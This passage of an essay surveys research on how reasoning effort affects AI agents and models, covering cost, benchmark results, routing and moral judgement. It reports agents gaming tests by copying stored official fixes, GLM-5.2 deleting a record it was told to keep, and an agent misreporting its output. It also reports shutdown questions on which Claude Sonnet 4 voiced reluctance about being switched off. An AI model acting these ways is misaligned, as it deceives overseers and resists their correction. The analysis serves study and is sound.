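Higher effort usually helped, but less reliably on agent tasks. Kimi K3 solved four fewer Terminal-Bench tasks at its top setting than at low, and GPT-5.6-sol fixed no more bugs at its top setting than at low. Turning reasoning off sometimes worked better than low effort. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7% on AIME with reasoning off and 72.3% at low effort, and Inkling got its best Terminal-Bench score, 42.7%, with reasoning off. The agent-task samples are small, so I wouldn't read much into a difference of a few points. The 95% interval around GPT-5.6-sol's 59.1% runs from 44% to 72%.

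The costs of higher effort are clearer. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, extra effort could not improve success, but it raised the average cost from \$0.27 at low effort to \$1.24 at the highest setting. Much of the increase came from making 28.4 calls to the model instead of 14.7, since every call adds a charge for rereading the agent's growing history. Turning reasoning off can raise costs for the same reason. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-luna made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

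If the extra effort costs about a dollar and a fix is worth \$20, then $g - \ell$ has to be at least about five percentage points for high effort to pay. That dollar doesn't include the user's time. Sun and colleagues estimate that, at the average US wage, waiting makes up 58% to 98% of the total cost of an agent's run for a user who sits and waits. $\kappa$ is much smaller for a user who does something else in the meantime.

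### Tasks gained and lost

A model's average score can rise with higher effort even if it loses tasks it used to solve, so Sun and colleagues compared which tasks each model solved at different effort levels. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models solved some tasks at low effort that they did not solve at high effort. GPT-5.6-sol gained five tasks and lost eight when moved from its second-highest effort setting to its highest, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

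We'd expect something like this even if the two settings were equally good. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 26 tasks at either setting, and its result on every other task is the same at both. Switching settings will then gain 6.5 tasks and lose 6.5 on average. If 13 results change at random, a split at least as uneven as eight to five comes up 58% of the time.

Repeated runs don't remove the problem. Sun and colleagues analysed four runs per task at each setting on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. They counted a task as lost only if the agent solved it at least once at the lower setting and failed all four times at the higher one. Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost twelve when effort was raised from high to extra high. But a task that an agent has a 20% chance of solving at both settings will look lost 24% of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude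 that such losses happen about as often as expected by chance, and they don't claim that higher effort lowered the agent's chances on any particular task.

The way developers train effort settings doesn't rule out real losses, however. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in the prompt. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for V4, with different length penalties, and distilled them into one model. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3's reward when it exceeded a token budget for the problem, and Inkling was trained with an effort number tied to a per-token penalty. Qwen3's reasoning is interrupted when the budget runs out. Two settings called "high" may therefore work quite differently. Most of these methods adjust the penalty for length without requiring the model to keep its earlier successes.

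Suppose that at high effort a model learns to rewrite its first solution. Rewriting raises its chance of success from 50% to 70% on 90 tasks out of 100, and lowers it from 100% to 80% on the other ten. The average success rate rises from 55% to 71%, so training will favour rewriting. But unless the model can tell the two kinds of task apart, it will do worse on the ten tasks that its first solution always solved.

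Wang proposes an experiment that could separate such losses from luck. Experimenters would assign runs of the same model on the same problem to different token budgets at random, sample many answers at each budget, and extract the final answers in the same way. They would then estimate

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{do}(B = b), \text{model}, \text{problem}),$$

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the budget $B$, instead of observing how long the model happened to reason. Wang's own data show why this is needed. On a set of visual puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, while the models' *failed* traces were about 26% longer than successful ones. Each model answered each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models. It can't tell us whether the failing models would have done better or worse with less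 time.

Running the experiment on agents would be expensive. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a drop in success rate from 60% to 50% on one task takes nearly 400 runs at each setting. At \$1.24 a run, the higher setting alone would cost about \$500 per task. Pooling similar tasks would cost less, but the result would again be an average across tasks.

### Models choosing their own effort

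Sun and colleagues also let the models choose their own effort settings. Each model read the task description and a list of settings, with a warning that longer thinking costs more. Without starting work, it had to name the lowest setting it predicted would solve the task. These choices had no consistent advantage over assigning the settings at random.

One reason may be that models are poor at forecasting their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and asked a second agent running on the same model to estimate the chance of success. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate before any work began was 99%, but it solved 22% of the tasks.

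Overconfident estimates could still help in choosing an effort level if they ranked the tasks correctly. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by pairing a random success with a random failure and checking how often the success had the higher estimate, where guessing gives 50%. For estimates made before the work, the rate was 62% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 64% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% for Gemini. After the agent had read the finished patch, the rates fell to 58%, 55% and 51%. The individual drops could be chance, but reading the patch clearly didn't help much. One agent gave itself a 45% chance of success on a task because the fix depended on a detail it couldn't look up. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible patch, but the patch failed.

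Asking partway through was no better for Claude. Its average estimate fell from 58% when Claude was a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and the estimate fell more on tasks Claude went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points).

Models predict their own success slightly better on simpler tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. All of them overestimated it, but most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance.

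Even a perfect forecast of failure at low effort isn't enough to choose an effort level, because high effort might fail too. In *ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026), open Qwen models chose among fixed options, first immediately and then after thinking. On multi-step decisions such as date arithmetic, thinking raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 52.3% to 87.5%. But having the model think whenever it was unsure of its immediate answer saved little computation, because thinking often didn't fix the decisions it was least sure of.

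Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about obscure facts correctly 50% of the time, with or without thinking, and questions about dates correctly 70% of the time without thinking and 98% after thinking. A rule that makes the model think longer when its confidence is low will spend that time on the obscure facts, even though thinking only improves its answers about dates.

Confidence was more useful for deciding when to skip thinking. Ding and colleagues used labelled examples to find a confidence level above which at most 5% of immediate answers should be wrong. Qwen3.5-27B could then answer 24.5% of 8,359 test decisions immediately, and 3.9% of those answers were wrong. The same procedure didn't let the smaller Qwen3.5-9B skip thinking on any of the decisions.

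### Predicting a later answer

A model that could predict what it would conclude at high effort would have much less need to choose an effort level. Naphade and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 could do this to some extent with ethical dilemmas. Across all their tasks, which also included predicting a word in the model's own upcoming reply, models tended to predict their own behaviour better than other models could predict it.

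Other tests are less encouraging. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in various ways on an evaluation. Their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24, even when they could see the exact questions. When they instead saw a record of their past behaviour, the correlation was 0.19, while a fixed outside model that read the same record reached 0.28. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that, in the tests it studied, a simple classifier that saw only a representation of the input performed as well as the models.

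When choosing an effort level, it makes little difference whether a good prediction comes from the model's self-knowledge or from the question itself. But if an outsider can predict just as well, there's no special reason to leave the choice to the model that will do the work.

An outside observer might even use information the model doesn't report. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers on models' internal activity and could predict from the first few reasoning tokens whether the answer would be right, even after controlling for the problem's difficulty. So a brief start on the reasoning may give a better basis for choosing an effort level than the task description does, though predicting whether the answer will be right doesn't show how much extra effort would help.

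### Training a router

A router is a program or model that decides how much computation each task gets. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to do its own routing on mathematics problems. A right answer earned a reward plus a bonus. The model got the whole bonus if it answered directly. If it reasoned first, the bonus shrank by the factor

$$e^{-\alpha T/\tau},$$

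where $T$ is the number of tokens it wrote, $\tau$ is the number the original model usually needed on that problem, and $\alpha$ is 0.9 times the original model's success rate. At the usual length, a problem that the original model always solved leaves 41% of the bonus. A problem it solved one time in ten leaves 91%. Thinking is therefore expensive on easy problems and nearly free on hard ones.

On AIME 2024, the trained model's chance of solving a problem in at least one of three attempts rose from 46% to 56%, and it wrote 28% fewer tokens. But DeepScaleR-Preview, which trained on the same problems without this kind of bonus, reached 58% with even fewer tokens, so most of the improvement probably came from practice at mathematics. The effect of routing is clearer on easier school problems, where When2Think matched DeepScaleR-Preview's accuracy with 23% fewer tokens.

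Routers can also choose effort more than once during a task. *Ares* (2026) picks low, medium or high effort before every step of a web agent's task, when the router has access to the current page and what the agent has already tried. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) has the agent repeatedly and explicitly decide what work to do next. With three frontier models on four benchmarks, this beat direct control in every comparison at the main budgets. The poor results for self-chosen effort may therefore be due more to choosing once, from a description, than to models' inability to manage their own work.

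### Starting low and escalating

The simplest way to avoid forecasting is to try low effort first and check the result. Sun and colleagues call their version naïve laddering. The agent first attempts the task at its lowest reasoning setting, and if the attempt fails an external check, it starts again at the highest setting.

Laddering matched or beat fixed top effort for every model on every benchmark. The method guaranteed this result, because Sun and colleagues calculated the scores from existing runs and counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at either low or top effort. The calculation is still useful for measuring the size of the gain and the change in cost. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol went from 83.0% to 88.6% and cost 17% less. DeepSeek V4 Flash also gained, but its cost rose by 88%.

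Some of this may come from having two attempts. On DeepSWE, Sun and colleagues compared laddering with two attempts at the same effort, again retrying only after a failure. The table gives success rates and average cost per task. For GLM-5.2, "low" refers to the model's lowest reasoning setting, which is named "high".

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8% (\$0.03) | 57.1% (\$0.31) | 70.6% (\$0.43) |
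| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7% (\$0.61) | 64.6% (\$1.69) | 72.0% (\$2.38) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6% (\$1.69) | 76.8% (\$3.80) | 79.9% (\$6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% (\$3.81) | 59.0% (\$10.99) | 64.2% (\$17.61) |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% (\$4.78) | 57.5% (\$5.50) | 61.5% (\$6.14) |

Two attempts at top effort did best for all five models, so low effort isn't especially good at solving the tasks that top effort misses. It is useful as a cheap way to find out which tasks are easy. For GPT-5.6-sol, making both attempts at top effort, rather than starting at low effort, adds 3.1 points and raises the cost by 59%.

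A second attempt helps little without a way to tell which attempt worked. In the Terminal-Bench comparison, GPT-5.6-sol solved about 68 of 88 tasks at low effort and 73 at top effort, and at least one of the two runs succeeded on 78. To get all 78, we would need a check that identifies the successful run. If we picked one of the two runs at random, we'd expect about 70 or 71 successes, fewer than from top effort alone.

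In this study the check was the benchmark's own grader, which is never wrong about the score. Most users have no such grader and would have to rely on their own tests or the model's opinion of its work. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents reviewing failed patches gave 72% of them at least a 70% chance of being correct. If GPT-5.6-sol's self-review were that lenient, and we retried at top effort only the patches it rated below 70%, we would retry only about three of the ten failed tasks that top effort could solve. The model would finish with about 71 successes, fewer than the 73 it gets by always using top effort.

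Telling the reviewer to look for bugs cut the share of failures it rated that highly to 45%. At that rate, laddering would roughly match fixed top effort, before counting any correct work that the stricter review rejected. (The models and tasks differ between the two studies, so these are rough figures.)

A developer can also measure how well a model's self-assessments predict its success before relying on them. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) asks the model to rate, before reasoning, how likely it is to know the answer and, after reasoning, how confident it is. The paper then fits a rule for which questions to retry, based on how well those two ratings tracked success.

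More effort doesn't make an agent's own checks reliable. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked their work more at their highest effort settings, in passing and failing runs alike. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the output did not meet it when graded. The low-effort run passed the same task.

### Passing the tests another way

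Higher effort also changed how the agents got their answers. SWE-Bench Pro uses issues that real projects have already fixed, and the original version of the benchmark left those fixes in each project's stored history. GPT-5.6-sol read the stored fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest effort level.

Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most of the internet. At low effort, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate barely changed, from 61.4% to 59.1%. At its top setting, it fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, which erased the 16-point gain from extra effort. Without the stored fixes, all eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower at their top settings. GPT-5.6-sol still tried to find answers online, on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at its top setting, but the restrictions blocked these attempts.

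With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-sol repaired one bug from the description and the code for \$0.19. At top effort, it did the same work, then searched the history, found the official fix, overwrote its own file with it, and confirmed that the two matched exactly. The tests passed both times, so the agent didn't need the official fix, but the top-effort run cost \$1.00.

Copying an existing fix might be fine for someone who just wants a working program. But the grader can't distinguish copying from solving the problem, so someone who wanted to know whether the agent could repair unfamiliar code would draw the wrong conclusion from its score. In Wang's formula, $V$ is the value of an answer by the *agent's* objective. If that objective is to pass the tests, more computation can be well worth it by that measure without benefiting the user.

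Dorst and colleagues' case for delegating assumes that the expert will use your goals. An agent that reasons longer may judge better how to pass the tests and still break that assumption, because it has had more time to find ways of passing that the user didn't have in mind. A user who raises the effort setting should therefore also recheck what the agent can access. On a Terminal-Bench task about cleaning up a repository, GLM-5.2 did more checking at its highest setting than at lower effort, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve. The lower-effort run left that record alone and passed.

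## Values and shutdown: longer reasoning where no answer key exists

It's harder to say what counts as a mistake when a model answers a question about its own values than when an agent deletes a record its user wanted to keep. Gema and colleagues, who found that longer reasoning made some models worse at counting fruit, also gave their nine models 15 sets of questions about safety. One of these, Survival Instinct, has 953 questions about whether the model objects to being switched off. In a typical question, developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, and the model must say whether it is okay with that. The score is the percentage of answers that express no wish to survive.

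Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 60% to 47% as the requested reasoning budget grew. OpenAI's o3 rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1 stayed at about 71–72%.

A fall of 13 points over 953 questions is too large to be chance. But the researchers chose to write about this test because its trends were clear, while most trends on the other safety tests were flat or noisy. On a few tests of whether models would accept changes to their goals, several models scored lower once they reasoned at all, but reasoning for longer made little further difference. The result is therefore limited to Sonnet 4 and one set of questions, and doesn't show that reasoning generally increases self-preservation in models.

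Sonnet 4's tone also changed. Without reasoning, it typically denied having any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, it acknowledged some preference for continuing to operate, but mostly discussed practical matters, such as whether a system that isn't useful should be discontinued. With 16,384 tokens, it often described "a deep reluctance" about no longer being able to talk to people and help them, and often questioned whether this preference was real or only simulated.

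A single long answer may not reflect a settled view either. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample. They also converted models' answers to open-ended safety questions into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and these varied more on questions where the models reasoned for longer. They could not measure bias because these questions have no correct answer.

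### What the longer answer could be right about

The Survival Instinct questions are scored against the answers their writers preferred, so an answer that scores badly isn't necessarily false. "I am not okay with that" could be a report of the model's inner state, a forecast that it would resist, or a judgement that switching it off would be wrong. If Sonnet 4 does prefer to continue, its answer after longer reasoning may be more honest and still get a worse score. If it has no such preference, the extra reasoning has led it to describe one anyway.

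We could check the forecast by watching what the model does when someone tries to switch it off. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models predicted their own behaviour poorly, so I wouldn't put much weight on the forecast alone. The judgement is harder to check. Trusting an expert means expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as you are, which requires a fact to be accurate about, and philosophers disagree about whether questions of value have such facts.

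Moral realists think that moral questions have correct answers. On their view, a model can have a credence that breaking a certain promise would be wrong, and everything said so far about trust applies to that credence. But nobody can score the answers, so evidence that longer reasoning is reliable has to come from other subjects, such as mathematics, and may not carry over. A reasoner can be excellent at working out what follows from a moral principle without being especially good at choosing principles.

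Another view is that a person's values are whatever they would endorse after ideal deliberation, with all the relevant information and no mistakes in reasoning. Suppose a woman wants to give money to a charity because she wrongly believes it vaccinates children. She would stop wanting to if she knew the truth, so her present wish doesn't settle what she values. On this view, reasoning about values can also be accurate or inaccurate, because there is a fact about what the ideal process would lead her to endorse. But actual reasoning only estimates the result of that process. Another 10,000 tokens might bring a model closer to what it would ideally endorse or take it further away.

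On a third view, deliberation partly creates the values it seems to uncover. Someone choosing between a monastery and a family may have no settled preference to discover, and will come to care about whichever life she commits to. If she predicts that she'll choose the family, she hasn't learned which life is better for her by her present values. Reflection doesn't apply, because there is no fixed claim that both her present and later credences are about. She can still think it better to decide after a month of thought than while drunk. Her reason for deferring to the result would then be that she approves of the process.

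### Defining preferences by long deliberation

Some proposals for controlling powerful AI use ideal deliberation directly. Nobody can write down everything they value, so the proposals specify a process for working it out, an approach the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good the author would judge it to be after idealised reflection. A powerful AI should then choose the action with the highest expected utility. It would need good estimates of what the author would conclude, but not a list of human values.

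In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to make such a definition exact. He believed his proposal was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He defined utility as the output of a computation that would take an extremely long time to finish. An AI couldn't run that computation, so it would have to reason about the result, and might do so poorly.

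*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version with smaller steps. You choose which future version of yourself to delegate to, perhaps one who has had another year to think in safe conditions. That person chooses the next delegate, and so on. You can judge whether next year's version of you is in a good position to think, even though you can't judge what the distant future should look like. Much later delegates may understand enough to judge that.

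The chain of delegation fails if you can't tell what state your delegate is really in. *Eliciting latent knowledge* centers on this problem. It describes an AI that plans actions that will look good on camera. Some of those plans might tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. Similarly, a delegate who only appears to be thinking clearly could pass every later choice to the wrong person.

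### Order, drift and the choice of an ideal

Even when someone deliberates carefully, the order in which they hear the arguments can determine which side they end up on. Suppose a woman is undecided between loyalty to her friends and strict impartiality, at 0.5 on a scale where 1 is complete loyalty. An argument for loyalty would move her up by 0.2 and an argument for impartiality would move her down by 0.2, but each has only half its effect if it goes against the way she already leans. If she hears the argument for loyalty first, she goes to 0.7 and then back to 0.6, still leaning toward loyalty. If she hears the argument for impartiality first, she goes to 0.3 and then up to 0.4, still leaning toward impartiality.

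Models may well have this problem, since when they reasoned about ChangeMyView posts, they tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. Someone who updated on evidence by the laws of probability wouldn't have it, because their final credence wouldn't depend on the order of the evidence.

Values can also drift a long way in small steps. Suppose each delegate in a chain gives some concern, such as animal welfare, 99% of the weight that the previous delegate gave it. Nobody in the chain would notice much change. After 100 steps the concern has 37% of its original weight, and after 500 it has less than 1%.

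The objection I find hardest to answer is that there are many ways to idealise someone. We could imagine her perfectly calm, or vividly aware of other people's suffering, and these two versions of her might want different things. Choosing between them seems to require the values that the process was meant to find. If we let her choose, she may be torn about that too, and if we ask what an idealised version of her would choose, we have to say which version. It isn't enough that a process leads her to endorse it, because successful brainwashing would do that as well.

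One reply is to run several separate deliberations and see where they agree. The woman who was undecided about loyalty could have the arguments presented in both orders. She would find that the two orders lead to different answers, and should conclude that these arguments don't settle the matter. If both orders led to the same answer, she could at least rule out order as the cause. The deliberations don't have to agree on everything. If they recommend different careers but all reject a life of cruelty, she can reject it too.

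The strength of agreement as evidence depends on what values are. On a moral realist view, copies of one model could agree because they share a mistake, as samples in a majority vote often do. If a person's values are what she would ideally endorse, agreement across all the reasonable idealisations comes much closer to settling what her values are, because there is no further fact for them to get wrong. She still has to decide which idealisations are reasonable.

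Another reply is to let the present self approve each step. That would stop Bob from accepting the opinions he'll have when drunk. It doesn't stop slow drift if each delegate approves only the next one, because by the hundredth step the person giving approval has already changed. Having the original person approve every step would prevent this, but then deliberation can't go beyond what she can follow. She might instead approve kinds of change in advance, for instance by accepting any change of mind that comes from learning a fact or noticing a contradiction and refusing any that comes from flattery or exhaustion. She can do this without knowing where the reasoning will lead, though someone could still manipulate her using only true facts.

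These replies work only if somebody can compare the results, stop the process and go back. That gives a model a reason not to act on a long chain of reasoning that concludes it should resist shutdown, even if it finds the reasoning convincing. If the reasoning has gone wrong, resisting would block the people most likely to catch the mistake.

### How much reasoning changes moral judgements

Experiments can measure how often longer reasoning changes a model's moral answers, though not which answers are right. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 scenarios, including trolley problems and questions about genetic editing and pandemic triage. Each model judged each scenario three times with reasoning off or at its minimum and three times with it on. The table compares the majority verdicts and the ethical theories the models said they were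 using.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Scenarios where the verdict changed | Scenarios where the stated theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Claude's 1% is almost no evidence about long reasoning, because 33 tokens is only a sentence or two. Some of the other changes could be chance. Depending on the model and mode, the three verdicts differed on up to seven scenarios, and a model that was evenly split on eight scenarios would change its majority verdict on about four of them if we asked again. In every model, reasoning changed the stated theory more often than the verdict, so the models often kept their conclusion but cited a different theory to justify it.

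When the models reasoned, they agreed more on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without reasoning. The average number of agreeing pairs of models, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7. We'd expect some of this rise anyway, because Madur selected these scenarios for their disagreement. On four of the other 79 scenarios, where the models had been unanimous, one model now dissented. Across all 100 scenarios, reasoning added only about 11 agreeing pairs out of 1,000.

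Giving more consistent verdicts across similar cases looks like an improvement on almost any moral view. Madur included ten sets of three scenarios that differed only in details such as a person's nationality or age. DeepSeek's verdict varied within three of the ten sets without reasoning and within one with it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two sets to one. These numbers are very small, and a model could be consistent by being equally harsh to everyone.

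*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a similar but partial correction. Claude Sonnet 4.6's moral verdicts depended slightly on an answer's position and on the word used for it. Maximum reasoning nearly removed the position effect, but the word effect persisted. The low-effort calls did not test reasoning, because Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of them.

Longer reasoning can also bring a model's actions closer to its own stated judgement. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), models faced pressure to do things they judged to be wrong. Asking them to think about what was at stake before acting made them more likely to follow their own judgement, and had a larger effect than a non-moral writing task of the same length. For the open model OLMo-3, naming the moral norm alone produced about a third of the effect. OLMo-3 rarely finished reasoning within its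 limit of 512 tokens. When the researchers allowed it 2,048 tokens on 16 scenarios, its decision changed on four, not all in the same direction.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the moral values expressed in models' reasoning were fairly stable in the early and middle steps but varied much more towards the end. The point at which a model stops reasoning may therefore affect the values it expresses.

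### Honesty without better arguments

The clearest trend comes from questions about honesty. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, wrote dilemmas in which telling the truth has a price. In one, your manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise of between \$1,000 and \$100,000. The open models they tested favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately. They favoured it more often after reasoning, and generally more still when told to reason for more sentences. (People, according to earlier studies that Yuan and colleagues cite, tend to become *less* honest when they have time to deliberate.)

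The evidence suggests that the models didn't change to honesty only because they found good arguments for it. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash read another model's reasoning, cut off just before the decision, and predict the outcome. It recognised 97% of the traces that ended in honesty but only 53% of those that ended in deception, so nearly half of the deceptive recommendations followed reasoning that seemed to lead to an honest one. Different models also changed to honesty on largely different dilemmas, which we wouldn't expect if a few strong arguments were responsible.

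Yuan and colleagues suggest that the honest answers are simply more stable. When they reworded a dilemma, sampled another answer or added random noise to a model's internal activity, deceptive answers changed much more often than honest ones. Each sentence of reasoning might then be another small disturbance. Suppose every sentence gives a deceptive answer a 10% chance of becoming honest and an honest answer a 1% chance of becoming deceptive. Whatever the sentences say, the share of honest answers will approach

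$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.01} \approx 91\%.$$

If the two chances were swapped, longer reasoning would lead to deception just as steadily. On this explanation, the longer answer is good because training happened to make honesty the stable default. A model with a bad default would also drift towards it as it reasoned, and we couldn't tell from the drift whether the default was good or bad.

### Consistent choices can still be bad

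Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers often test whether a model's choices are consistent with each other. One of the usual standards is transitivity, which requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you also prefer A to C. Someone who prefers C to A instead will pay a little to swap C for B, a little more to swap B for A, and a little more to swap A for C. She ends up with C again and has less money.

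Reasoning seems to help models meet such standards. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models on four of these standards, including transitivity, by having them choose between gambles. According to Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026), it found widespread violations, but substantially fewer in models that used additional reasoning tokens. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar result, in which models chose almost completely rationally with step-by-step reasoning. Without it, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether.

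Consistency is harder to find in moral choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether a single ranking of moral principles could account for the choices of five models, each on 12 sets of scenarios. A ranking could account for the choices in 36 of the 60 sets. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking. Only eight of the 60 sets met a stricter standard, which required the model to follow its ranking at least about 90% of the time.

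Inconsistent choices can't all be right, but there are good and bad ways to remove the inconsistency. With three options, there are eight patterns of preference between pairs, and six of them are transitive. One of the six ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above profit, and another ranks them in the reverse order. A test of transitivity rules out the two intransitive patterns but gives no basis for choosing among the six transitive ones.

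Andrews makes the same point about richer standards. He uses theorems showing that a model whose choices meet these standards acts as if it had definite beliefs and goals, but both "could be terrible". He also cites work in which larger models mostly met the standards for rational choice and sometimes had unappealing goals. He notes that consistency predicts accuracy in forecasting, but researchers could establish this only because they learned how the events turned out. Sonnet 4 could become perfectly consistent about shutdown by accepting it in all 953 questions or by objecting to it in all of them.
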